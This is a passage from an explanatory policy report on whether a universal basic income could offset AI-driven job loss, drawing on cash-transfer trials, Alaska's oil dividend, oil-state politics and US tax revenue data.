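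A basic income would replace the smallest share of lost wages if AI mainly replaces well-paid people. In the Miami Herald's *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income*, the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards put average pay at about $250,000 for the top tenth of workers and $45,000 for everyone else. A payment of $12,000 a year would replace about 5 percent of the average wage for the top tenth and 27 percent for the rest. Edwards called basic income "profoundly inadequate" because someone who falls from a good job to a bad one loses benefits and a predictable income as well as pay. She would prefer better unemployment insurance, higher labor standards and free child care.

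Her evidence on predictability, though, partly supports a basic income, because a fixed monthly payment would help households whose income varies. She cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 42 percent of households with incomes under $25,000 said their income differed every month.

Businesses would also lose sales if many high earners lost their salaries. Quartz cited an estimate by Moody's Analytics that households earning more than $250,000 accounted for nearly half of US consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. A basic income of $1,000 a month would replace little of the spending lost.

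### A floor under other income

Santens rejects Porter's $53,000 test because he thinks of a basic income as a floor, to which people add whatever they earn. He compares Porter's calculation to pricing a private boarding school for every child and concluding that public education is impossible. He expects AI to disrupt perhaps 10 to 25 percent of jobs, so most people would still have wages. He thinks most of those who lost their wages would find other work, often at lower pay.

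Santens also accuses Porter of presenting a false choice. Porter argued that a broad consumption tax would be a ridiculous way to fund a basic income if AI's effects are severe, and that a basic income is unnecessary if they are mild. Santens replies that the likely outcome is in between, with years of job changes and falling pay for many people and plenty of income left to tax.

His argument is good in that middle case. A worker who earned $60,000 might find a new job at $40,000. Before tax, a $16,000 payment would make up most of the $20,000 loss. But with the 50 percent tax, a single person breaks even at $32,000, so this worker would keep none of the payment. The tax keeps the net cost low, but it also makes the basic income useless to a displaced worker who still earns a moderate wage, except as insurance in case the new job disappears too.

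A basic income meant as a floor can also do less for displaced workers. It would replace much of the retail worker's lost wage, but the programmer would still need another job or other support. If AI eventually leaves most people without paid work, they would have no wages to add to the basic income and would live at the poverty line. In that case, Porter's much larger payment would be a fair test of the plan after all.

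### Would abundance keep prices from rising?

A basic income might not need new taxes if Elon Musk is right that government checks would not cause inflation. Fortune (2026) reported that in June he went further and predicted deflation, a general fall in prices. When users of his social network X asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, he replied that everyone could have one because output would be "several orders of magnitude higher" than today's (eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*).

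The basic logic is sound, since if people spend 30 percent more money on ten times as many goods, the average price falls by 87 percent. But AI can't multiply everything people buy, and the price changes for individual goods can differ widely from the average.

In a hypothetical town with 100 households and 100 identical homes, each household has an income of $50,000 and spends $15,000 on rent. AI then increases the output of everything except housing tenfold, and the government prints $15,000 for each household. If people still spend 30 percent of their income on housing, rent rises to $19,500 while other prices fall sharply. If they spend half their income on housing because other goods are cheaper, rent rises to $32,500. Musk would be right that there was no overall inflation, but a household with only the $15,000 payment could not pay its rent.

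A payment funded by taxes is less of a problem because it redistributes spending power without adding to it, but it can still raise rents for cheap apartments. If eleven people want ten cheap apartments and each gets another $300 a month, each can bid $300 more. One person still goes without an apartment, and the landlords may collect much of the money.

In both examples, rents rise mainly because the number of homes is fixed. In reality, builders can put up more, and robots could make construction much cheaper. A basic income is also the same everywhere, so people who no longer need to live near an office could move to places with empty homes. How far rents rise would depend largely on whether local governments allow building where people want to live.

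The supply of land in a particular place is harder to increase. A city can replace a small building with a tower, but it can't put every household next to the same park or give everyone a penthouse. Part of the appeal of a penthouse is having something that others don't, which more output can't provide to everyone. People with large incomes from AI would therefore continue to outbid people who live on a basic income.

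Musk's abundance would also take time. Even a hundredfold increase in output would take about 28 years at 18 percent a year, the growth rate after full automation in Korinek and Suh's model. Until then, the government could safely print only as much money as the growth in output could absorb. Santens makes this more limited argument, suggesting that new money could fund part of a basic income while AI pushes prices down, with taxes paying for the rest.

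If the government let prices fall instead, people without debts would benefit, but the amount people owe wouldn't fall with prices. The programmer's groceries might cost half as much, but the mortgage would still be $3,000 a month.

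## What have cash trials found, and can cash stand in for a job?

A basic income costs more if it leads people to work less, because the taxes that fund it then raise less. To test whether people do work less, researchers have given some people money without conditions and compared them with similar people who got little or nothing. Several of these trials also measured health and happiness.

### Cash for some people in rich countries

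In Texas and Illinois, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they joined. The larger payment added about 40 percent to the average household's income. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the larger payment lowered the share of people in work by 3.9 percentage points and cut the average working week by one to two hours. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by 29 cents.

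The estimated fall in employment depends on the data used. It is about 2 points using surveys alone, in line with OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, a summary from the organization behind the study. It is 6.6 points using state payroll records alone. The 3.9-point estimate combines the two.

The trial gives little support to Santens's hope that a basic income would help people move into better work. Recipients who were out of work stayed out slightly longer, an average of 8.6 months instead of 7.8, but they didn't end up in better jobs. They were no more likely to start a business and spent no more time on child care. Younger recipients may have studied more, but most of the freed time went to leisure. People spent nearly all of the money left after making up for lower earnings.

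The health results were also disappointing. A companion paper quoted in The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?* found no improvement in physical health or access to medical care. Mental health improved in the first year, but by the second year recipients were doing no better than the control group.

Other American trials look better for employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counted 122 US pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the 30 paid 500 people or more, and small trials can easily miss or exaggerate an effect of a few points.

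Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) goes further and concludes that cash strengthens employment. Its evidence includes randomized trials, but also weaker study designs and participants' own accounts. The Texas and Illinois trial shows why a control group matters. Recipients' employment rose from 58 to 72 percent as the pandemic eased, but the control group's rose from 59 to 74 percent.

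A German trial paid €1,200 a month for three years, from 2021 to 2024, to 107 people who lived alone, and compared them with 1,580 others. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no change in employment. But with so few recipients, the trial could rule out only changes of more than 5 percentage points in either direction, so it could have missed a fall as large as the American one. Recipients reported working about 1.3 hours less a week, which is close to the American result.

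The two trials differ much more on well-being. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that the German payments improved mental health by 0.31 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.43. A gain of 0.31 would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 62 percent of it. Recipients' sense of purpose also rose. A March 2026 update found that, on average, 91 percent of the overall gain remained in surveys 6 and 18 months after the payments ended.

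Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the German money did more because each recipient lived alone and controlled all of it, while the average American household in the trial had three people. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net. Another likely reason is that the Germans saved about a third of their payments, around €14,000 each over three years, while the Americans built up no clear savings. The Germans may therefore still have had savings to draw on 18 months after the last payment.

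In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month with no conditions (Kela, *Basic income experiment*, 2020). The money replaced a benefit of the same size, so recipients were no richer at first, but they could keep it if they found work. *Removing welfare traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022) found that this change let people keep an extra 23 cents of each euro they earned in a full-time job, yet employment in the first year didn't measurably change.

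From November 2017 to October 2018, people receiving Finland's basic income worked 78 days on average, 6 more than the control group, according to Finland Toolbox's *Finland’s Basic Income Experiment 2017–2018*. But the government introduced new rules for unemployed people in 2018, which makes even this small difference hard to interpret. Recipients were also more satisfied with their lives and reported less mental strain (Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020)).

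### Cash for a whole village or state

In 2018, the charity GiveDirectly began paying every adult in 44 Kenyan villages about $22.50 a month, enough for the most basic needs, and promised to continue for 12 years. Adults in 80 other villages got the same monthly amount for two years, those in 71 villages got a single payment of about $500, and those in 100 villages got nothing. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports results after nearly two years, when the three paid groups had received similar totals.

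In the villages with the 12-year promise, people worked as much as before but in different jobs. They did less paid farm labor and more work for themselves, mostly in small shops. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25 percent, and their income after costs nearly doubled. Fewer people reported depression.

The single payment helped businesses about as much as the promise of 12 years of monthly payments, while the two-year payments helped less. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of saving and borrowing. If stocking a shop costs $500, someone who gets $500 at once can open it immediately, but someone who gets $22.50 a month would have to save every cent for about 22 months. Saving that long is more worthwhile if the payments will continue for another decade than if they are about to stop. Only 13 percent of households had a bank account, and people promised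 12 years of payments were far more likely to join savings clubs, whose members take turns receiving the pooled money.

The main reason cash created so much more business activity in Kenya than in Texas and Illinois seems to be that the Kenyan villages had profitable opportunities that people couldn't afford to take. Low-income Americans could usually find a job without buying anything first, and $1,000 a month didn't make better jobs available. Paying a whole village also gives its new shops more customers, while 1,000 recipients spread across two large regions have no noticeable effect on local sales.

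Long-term results from the Kenyan trial will take years. In a separate cash program in Siaya, one of the trial's two counties, recipients and their neighbors were still spending more up to seven years later, according to early, unpublished findings described by GiveDirectly.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents, including children, a yearly dividend from a state investment fund. The dividend has mostly been between $1,000 and $2,000 a person since 1996. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of states that resembled it before the payments began. It found no effect on employment, but the share of Alaskans working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher.

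Jones and Marinescu think two effects roughly canceled out. Studies of lottery winners suggest the extra income should have lowered employment by about 1.7 points, while studies of local spending suggest the purchases it paid for should have raised employment by about 1.0 point. The expected net effect was a fall of only 0.7 points, so finding no fall is weak evidence about the effect of a payment ten times as large. A different study compared Alaskans with one another and found that larger dividends reduced hours worked, but that method can't detect jobs created by spending across the whole state.

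Bacher, Herrera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *A Replication of Jones & Marinescu (2022)*, reran the analysis with other software, methods and control variables. Each time, they again found no job losses. The rise in part-time work shrank to almost nothing with two of the alternative methods, so that finding is much less certain.

### What no trial could test

A basic income large enough to live on, paid to everyone for life, has never had a trial.

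| Place | Payment | Duration | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | About 40% of household income | 3 years | 1,000 people |
| Germany | 46% to 110% of household income | 3 years | 107 people |
| Finland | Same as the benefit it replaced | 2 years | 2,000 unemployed people |
| Kenya | Enough for the most basic needs | 12 years | All adults in 44 villages |
| Alaska | Mostly $1,000 to $2,000 a year | Permanent | Nearly all residents |

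People who know that their payments will stop in three years have a good reason to keep their jobs, because they will need the wages again. Permanent payments might therefore reduce work more than the trials suggest. In Texas and Illinois, the effect on work grew over time, and recipients did more to look for jobs in the final year, perhaps because the payments were about to end. But temporary payments can also encourage people to take time off while they can afford it, so the trials could either understate or overstate the effect of permanent payments.

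None of the recipients had to fund the payments through higher taxes. About 140,000 private donors paid for the German trial, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. In Kenya, the money came from abroad and equaled about 15 percent of what villages would otherwise have spent. A country that taxes its own residents to pay a basic income doesn't get that boost from outside money. The tax, such as the 50 percent rate in Santens's estimate, also weakens the incentive to work. The Finnish trial is mildly reassuring, because a large change in incentives made little difference. But its participants were all unemployed, and they may have lacked suitable job offers more than incentives.

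The trials' most important limitation for the AI plan is that they took place where jobs existed. They show what happens when people who can work for pay get extra money, but the plan is meant for people who can't. The Kenya trial doesn't show how cash affects people without work either, because 73 percent of the households had their own farms.

The Basic Income Earth Network's *UBI was already justified* (2026) describes a pilot that comes closer. Two nonprofits planned to pay $1,000 a month for a year to 25 to 50 workers who had lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. The pilot could produce useful accounts of how people cope, but the group is too small to measure effects on employment, and its members can still look for work elsewhere.

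### When working less is a loss

Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), by economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, argues that the relevant cost of reduced work is the lost tax revenue. Suppose someone who earns $20 an hour and pays 25 percent in tax uses a basic income to work one hour less. They lose $15 in take-home pay and gain an hour they value at least as much, or they would have kept working. The other $5 is tax that someone else now has to pay. In the German trial, the best estimate of the lost tax revenue was €90 a month for each €1,200 payment, or 7.5 percent, with a margin of error that included zero.

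It matters today when people work less, because governments depend on taxes from wages and employers need the workers. If a nurse cuts her hours and the hospital can't replace her, patients wait longer.

People quitting work would reduce output less if there were too few jobs. When ten people want eight jobs, someone who quits makes room for one of the two without work, and the economy produces about as much as before. A basic income that led some people to quit would then help share out the remaining work.

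It would also be lower if AI produced nearly everything. In the 100-worker economy from the discussion of Restrepo's model, each worker adds $50,000 a year, so output falls by $250,000 if they all work 5 percent less. That is 2.5 percent of output when there is enough compute to do the work of another 100 people, but only 0.05 percent when there is enough to do the work of 10,000. If the government could tax the owners of the compute, its revenue would barely fall.

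US unemployment is 4.0 percent, so neither condition holds yet. A fall in hours is therefore a real drawback of starting a basic income now, but it is a poor reason to reject one for a future in which most work has disappeared.

### What a job provides besides pay

Richards argues that a basic income would trap millions of people in dependency and purposelessness, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that it would turn them into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". Richards offers no trial evidence for this. In the trials above, most recipients who could work kept working, and those in the German trial reported a greater sense of purpose.

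But the German result doesn't show that cash can replace a job, because recipients kept their jobs. Bohmann and colleagues think staying in work probably contributed to the gains. They cite the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who argued that employment provides five things besides income: a structure for the day, social contact, a shared purpose, status and regular activity.

An experiment in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl gives better evidence about these benefits. It offered a guaranteed job to long-term unemployed residents, and nearly all accepted. Their incomes rose by only €153 a month on average, but Economics for Inclusive Prosperity reports large improvements in all five of Jahoda's benefits. Such a small increase in income seems unlikely to explain these improvements.

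Kasy and Lehner conclude that cash doesn't reliably provide what these jobs did, and that people who have been out of work for a long time may need a job more than others do. Many of the Austrian participants had several other disadvantages. A laid-off programmer with savings, friends and hobbies might miss the structure of a job less.

### Is the harm in losing work, or in losing it while others keep theirs?

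Many studies have found that unemployed people are much less happy than people with jobs. One explanation is that they have lost the five benefits Jahoda described. Another is that they feel ashamed because people expect them to work. If the harm comes from losing these benefits, mass displacement would spread it to everyone who lost a job, and it might get worse as workplaces closed and people lost the friendships they had there. But if the harm comes from stigma, each person would suffer less as joblessness became normal.

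Andrew Clark found evidence of stigma in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), which followed British workers over several years. Unemployed people felt less bad when their partner was also unemployed or when unemployment in their region was higher, and this pattern was much stronger for men. This is hard to explain if a job's daily structure is all that matters, because other people's unemployment doesn't replace that structure, though it might provide company during the day.

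Retirement allows a cleaner comparison, because people who go straight from unemployment to retirement have no job before or after. Using German data, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that these people's life satisfaction rose substantially, while people who retired from a job reported little change on average. The main change for the unemployed was that nobody expected them to work any more.

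This is strong evidence that stigma accounts for much of the unhappiness. It also suggests that people can live well without a job if they have money and a respected place in society, as many students and full-time parents do. But retirees usually have decades of work behind them, a pension they feel they earned, and many friends who have stopped working too. A 23-year-old who never gets a first job has none of these advantages.

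The Texas and Illinois trial may show slight signs of the same stigma. Recipients were 4.3 percentage points more likely than the control group to report a health problem or disability that limited their work, although the difference had faded by the final survey. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that recipients may have received more diagnoses, or that some who weren't working preferred to think of themselves as unable to work. The companion paper found that access to medical care didn't improve, which makes the first explanation less likely.

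A universal payment could remove one source of shame, since getting a check that everyone gets doesn't mark anyone as a failure. It wouldn't remove the shame of being out of work when most neighbors have jobs. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, about 14 million people would lose the structure and company of work while most others still had jobs. Under both explanations, a monthly payment would only partly relieve the harm to them.

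## Would people who live on public payments keep their political power?

A job gives people something to withhold. If a city's bus drivers strike, the buses stop and the city has to negotiate. People who live on a basic income can't strike, because nobody relies on their work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this loss of bargaining power could eventually cost people their income as well. Their argument has four steps:

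1. Governments and companies treat ordinary people well partly because they need their work, taxes and military service.
2. Advanced AI could remove that need.
3. Whoever controls a public payment can cut it.
4. A basic income is therefore secure only while the people who receive it have power from some other source, such as votes that count.

### Why governments look after people they need

Drago and Laine call states, corporations and other large organizations "powerful actors". They think these actors care about ordinary people both because people bring in money and because people can remove them from power by voting or revolting.

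Suppose a government spends $1 billion on schools, and the pupils later earn an extra $5 billion as a result. If the government taxes those earnings at 30 percent, it gets $1.5 billion back, so even a selfish government would build the schools. If AI does the work the pupils would have done, the extra earnings disappear, and the government might still build the schools but would no longer profit from them.

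Governments also need people to enforce their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that even a dictator has to keep them reasonably content. Drago and Laine cite an example from research on ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons could dominate everyone else. Iron later let rulers arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

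Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the implicit influence people have because institutions can't run without them. They suspect that implicit influence matters more and is easy to overlook because "we have never seen its absence".

The main dispute is over how much people's good treatment depends on their usefulness. Drago and Laine write that powerful actors "don’t care about you out of the goodness of their heart". But they also say that states came to care more about people over the past few centuries because of moral and political change since the Enlightenment and because of greater wealth. Rich countries pay for the lifelong care of severely disabled people who will never repay the cost in taxes, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone.

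AI could also make public payments cheaper relative to the economy. If US output grew tenfold, the gross cost of the poverty-line payment discussed earlier would fall from about 17 percent of output to 1.7 percent. At that cost, a country that taxed AI companies to fund a basic income wouldn't fall far behind countries that didn't, though Drago and Laine worry that it would fall behind.

The same numbers illustrate what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The recipients would be no poorer than before, but their share of the economy would have shrunk by nine tenths, and businesses would have less reason to care what they wanted. Under absolute disempowerment, which is worse, people can't meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

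### What changes when the government pays the citizen

Most governments today depend on tax revenue from people who work. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. They suggest watching this figure. If it rises toward the roughly 75 percent that oil supplies in Saudi Arabia, the government no longer depends much on its citizens' earnings.

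A basic income funded by AI companies would also change the government's financial incentives. A government now loses tax revenue when a nurse stops working, but if it paid her $16,000 a year instead, it would save money by ending the payments. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people would lose their economic influence over the state, and that "the state would now have gained economic leverage over humans". A government could use that leverage openly by stopping payments to protesters, or it could let inflation erode the payments because nobody could make it raise them.

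This problem would arise only if AI replaced nearly all work. Even in the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, most workers still have jobs in 2030. The government would still need their taxes, and many of them would have unemployed relatives.

People might also use their power before they lose it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while human institutions weaken. Voters who lost their jobs could demand limits on AI while governments still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because companies that profit from replacing workers would have more and more money to influence policy and public opinion. *Position* (2026), which favors token taxes, urges governments to pass them early, while governments still have an incentive to look after their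 citizens.

### What oil states show

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing people's work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. The "resource curse" is the tendency of resource-rich countries to have worse governments or poorer citizens than one would expect from their wealth. Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after it. They expect that once powerful actors have AI that can do people's work, "they will lose their incentives to invest in people".

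The effects of oil money vary widely. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman's ruler expanded public services, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* is therefore wrong to include Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

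Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who shares out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolts hopeless. If they are right, AI could leave rulers with less reason to share than oil does, because rulers of oil states still need people to guard them.

Researchers disagree about how general the resource curse is. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2018) found that most published studies are consistent with it but that scholars dispute how it works. Oil-rich autocracies might have been autocracies even without oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) argued that earlier studies had missed lasting differences between countries that could explain this. It used data going back to 1800 to follow countries over time, and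 found no evidence of a resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. They attribute this to governments in developing countries taking over oil profits in the 1970s that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil hinders democracy only when the government collects the money.

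A government can use AI companies to fund a basic income only if it can tax them, but if those taxes raise enough money, it no longer depends on its people's earnings.

The evidence that oil keeps autocrats in power is much stronger than the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, the best-known example, had a stable democracy, working courts and little corruption before it found oil. Its national investment fund is now worth more than $300,000 per resident.

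Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall well, but not how it would treat people whose work it didn't need. Drago and Laine class Norway as a rentier state, but by their own figures oil supplies about 30 percent of the government's revenue. Most of the rest comes from an economy that still needs Norwegian workers.

### How Alaska's dividend shrank

The Alaskan dividend discussed earlier is a closer comparison, because the money comes from the state's oil. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which receives at least 25 percent of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and minerals. The constitution protects the fund's principal, but legislators can spend its earnings, and the dividend isn't in the constitution, as Fortune (2023) explained.

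In a 1977 survey, Alaskans ranked cash payments and revenue sharing 19th out of 22 possible uses of the state's Permanent Fund, according to Cole's *Bull feathers, Jay Hammond and the purpose of the Permanent Fund*. Jay Hammond, then governor, pushed for payments anyway. The main argument for them, according to the Basic Income Earth Network, was that people who received money from the fund would stop legislators from wasting it.

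This worked for a long time. The first payments, in 1982, were $1,000 each. The state then followed a formula that paid out 10.5 percent of the fund's income over the previous five years, or slightly more than half of an average year's income. In a 1999 advisory referendum, the state asked voters whether it could use part of the fund's earnings to balance its budget. The proposal promised dividends of at least $1,700 for two years and about $1,340 after that, but 83 percent voted no, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*.

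In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, Alaska Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, reducing it from $1.362 billion to $696 million. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority but didn't hold a vote. One serving and two former legislators sued. The state supreme court ruled in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that legislators must approve the money every year and that the governor can veto it. The dividend formula is still in state law, but legislators and the governor don't have to follow it.

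| Year | Paid per person | Formula amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | About $2,000 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | More than $2,300 |
| 2019 | $1,606 | About $2,910 |

The 2016 formula amount follows from the size of the veto, and the 2017 amount comes from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). The 2019 estimate comes from Keithley, who argues for larger dividends, in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (2026).

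Alaska's dividend in 2025 was $1,000, the smallest ever after inflation. The governor had proposed about $3,900, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). In 2026, nearly 600,000 people were due $1,200 each, including $200 for energy costs (The Cordova Times' *$1,200 PFDs coming beginning Oct. 1* (2026)), or about $700 million in total. The state's general budget received more than five times as much from the fund in the latest financial year, $3.8 billion, and the fund still grew to $91.9 billion (Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026)).

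Hammond had predicted something like this. Legislators abolished the state income tax over his objections. He warned that this would cut "the one string connecting the citizen’s pocketbook to the government purse", and he expected it to create pressure to take money from the fund when oil revenue fell. In *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (Stone, 2026), Gary Stevens, the president of the state senate, defended the smaller dividends. He argued that without the fund's money the state would need an income or sales tax to pay for its services.

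Cutting the dividend is much like a tax that falls hardest on the poor. A $1,000 cut is 5% of income for someone who makes $20,000, but only 0.5% for someone who makes $200,000. A rich Alaskan might prefer a smaller dividend to an income tax, while a poor one would usually be better off with the tax and the full dividend. Hammond added that an income tax would reach the nonresidents who made up about a quarter of the state's workforce.

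Alaska's experience clearly supports the claim that whoever controls a payment can cut it, even when nearly every voter receives it. It gives much less support to the fear that a government will neglect people whose taxes it doesn't need. The state gets most of its general revenue from the fund and oil, yet it has remained a democracy, and its two largest expenses in 2025 were education and health, according to the reporter James Brooks. Much of the money withheld from dividends paid for services that Alaskans use. But Alaska is also part of a country whose federal government and courts depend on taxpayers in all 50 states, and Alaska's employers still need workers.

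### Would votes and laws protect the payments?

Pensioners have lost the bargaining power that comes from work, and many live mostly on public payments. Yet American politicians are notoriously afraid to cut Social Security, the public pension. If pensioners can defend their income with votes alone, perhaps everyone could.

Pensioners are an encouraging but incomplete comparison for people living on a basic income. They paid contributions for decades, so most people think they have earned the money. They also have allies whose taxes the government needs: working children who would otherwise have to support them, and younger workers who expect to retire someday. If nobody worked, recipients of a basic income would outnumber any group of pensioners, but they would have no working allies and would have to rely on officials to respect elections.

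As long as elections matter, a universal payment has a political advantage because every voter receives it. Alaskans showed little interest in dividends in 1977 but voted overwhelmingly to defend them in 1999, which suggests that receiving a payment can lead people to support it. Politicians still seem to fear those supporters a little. Brooks reported that since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years.

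But people who all receive a payment can disagree about its size. In the five-person country used earlier to explain net cost, two people paid more in tax than they received, and both would gain if the government cut the payment and the tax together. Alaska's politicians have argued about the dividend in every legislative session since 2016, according to the Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund dividend is $1,702*. People who depended on a basic income for their rent would probably fight harder than Alaskans do for an extra $1,000 a year. But they would have less money to spend on campaigning, and AI companies might lobby against the taxes that funded their payments.

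Constitutional protection could help. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund, which has survived intact. It doesn't protect the dividend, which has fallen to about half of what the formula would pay, even though the same voters and politicians have controlled both. If the dividend had been protected too, the state would have had to raise taxes or cut services instead.

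The main drawback of guaranteeing payments in a constitution is the loss of flexibility. The delegates who wrote Alaska's original constitution considered it "a fiscal evil" to reserve revenue for one purpose, because legislators couldn't move the money when needs changed. If a constitution guaranteed everyone $16,000 a year and AI revenue fell by half, the government might have to close hospitals to keep paying. Guaranteeing a fixed share of the revenue would be safer for the budget, but people's income would fall just when the economy was doing badly.

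Giving people shares in their own names might protect them better, since the returns would not depend on a yearly vote and the government would have to confiscate property to stop them. But both constitutional rights and property rights depend on independent courts and officials who obey them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could replace the judges, clerks and police whose cooperation a government now needs to break the law.

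Drago and Laine likewise write in *The Intelligence Curse* that institutional solutions alone "won't be stable". They want democratic reforms alongside technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful, such as AI tools that people control themselves and that add to their skills. Such tools would preserve people's bargaining power for as long as a person with an AI can do something valuable that the AI can't do more cheaply alone. In Restrepo's model of full automation, that advantage eventually disappears.

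### Why critics distrust support from AI companies

Some critics suspect that people who propose a basic income want to keep power for themselves. Bélisle-Pipon (2025), in *AI, universal basic income, and power*, notes that much of the recent attention to the idea has come from AI's wealthiest leaders rather than from grassroots groups. He calls their story a form of "symbolic violence", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for domination that people come to accept as natural. On this view, a basic income lets technology leaders appear generous while they keep the wealth and influence that make the payments necessary. Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, adds that such proposals treat job loss as inevitable, when it depends partly on choices about which technologies to build and who controls them.

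The economist Noreena Hertz argued that Sam Altman wants governments to share out the returns from AI while a very rich few keep the chips, models and platforms. This is not quite fair to Altman, who has talked about collective ownership of compute or shares. But a small share of a company entitles people to some of its profits without giving them any real say in what it does.

Motives don't settle whether a policy is good. In *From innovation to inequality*, White (2025) acknowledged that people can be cynical about Silicon Valley's reasons for supporting a basic income, but pointed out that others with no such interest support it too. A payment that covers someone's rent is just as useful if its proposer wanted to avoid stricter regulation. The critics' suspicion is more useful as a reason to check a proposal's details, especially who sets the amount, who can reduce it, and whether the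 money comes from a tax that legislators control or from a company that could stop paying.

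## What could governments tax if wages shrink?

The Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget forecasts for Congress, projects that the US government will collect $1.8 trillion in payroll tax in 2026, more than four times the $404 billion it will collect in corporate income tax. Payroll tax applies only to pay from work, so if AI moves income from workers to companies, that income would no longer be subject to payroll tax and would instead come under the corporate income tax, which raises much less.

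### How much revenue depends on work

Wages also supply most of the individual income tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate in *The future of tax policy* that about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor. Payroll taxes supply about 36 percent of federal revenue. Individual income taxes supply about 49 percent, but roughly a fifth of that comes from business and investment income. The remaining 39 percent comes from labor, which brings labor's total to 75 percent.

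*If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research organization RAND, puts the share at two thirds. The difference seems to come mainly from what counts as labor. The three-quarters figure includes tax on retirement income, which people keep paying even if AI takes over their old job. If retirement income supplies about a sixth of the individual income tax, leaving it out lowers three quarters to two thirds. RAND's full report, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), also gives a figure of 84 percent, but that is the share from all payroll and individual taxes, including what investors pay on their dividends.

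The effect on revenue also depends on whose jobs disappear. Wenger cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest. These people pay a lot of tax. An unmarried lawyer who earns $300,000 brings the federal government about $100,000 a year in payroll and income tax, while six unmarried people who earn the same amount between them, $50,000 each, bring it about $69,000.

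### One job, four outcomes

RAND's researchers consider four scenarios, based on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether the sellers of AI charge monopoly prices or roughly what the AI costs to run.

Suppose an unmarried worker earns $100,000 a year. The employer also pays $7,650 in payroll tax, so the job costs $107,650. The government collects about $28,500 of that, made up of $15,300 in payroll tax from the employer and worker combined and about $13,200 in income tax. Replacing the worker with an AI service that costs $20,000 a year then saves the employer $87,650 a year.

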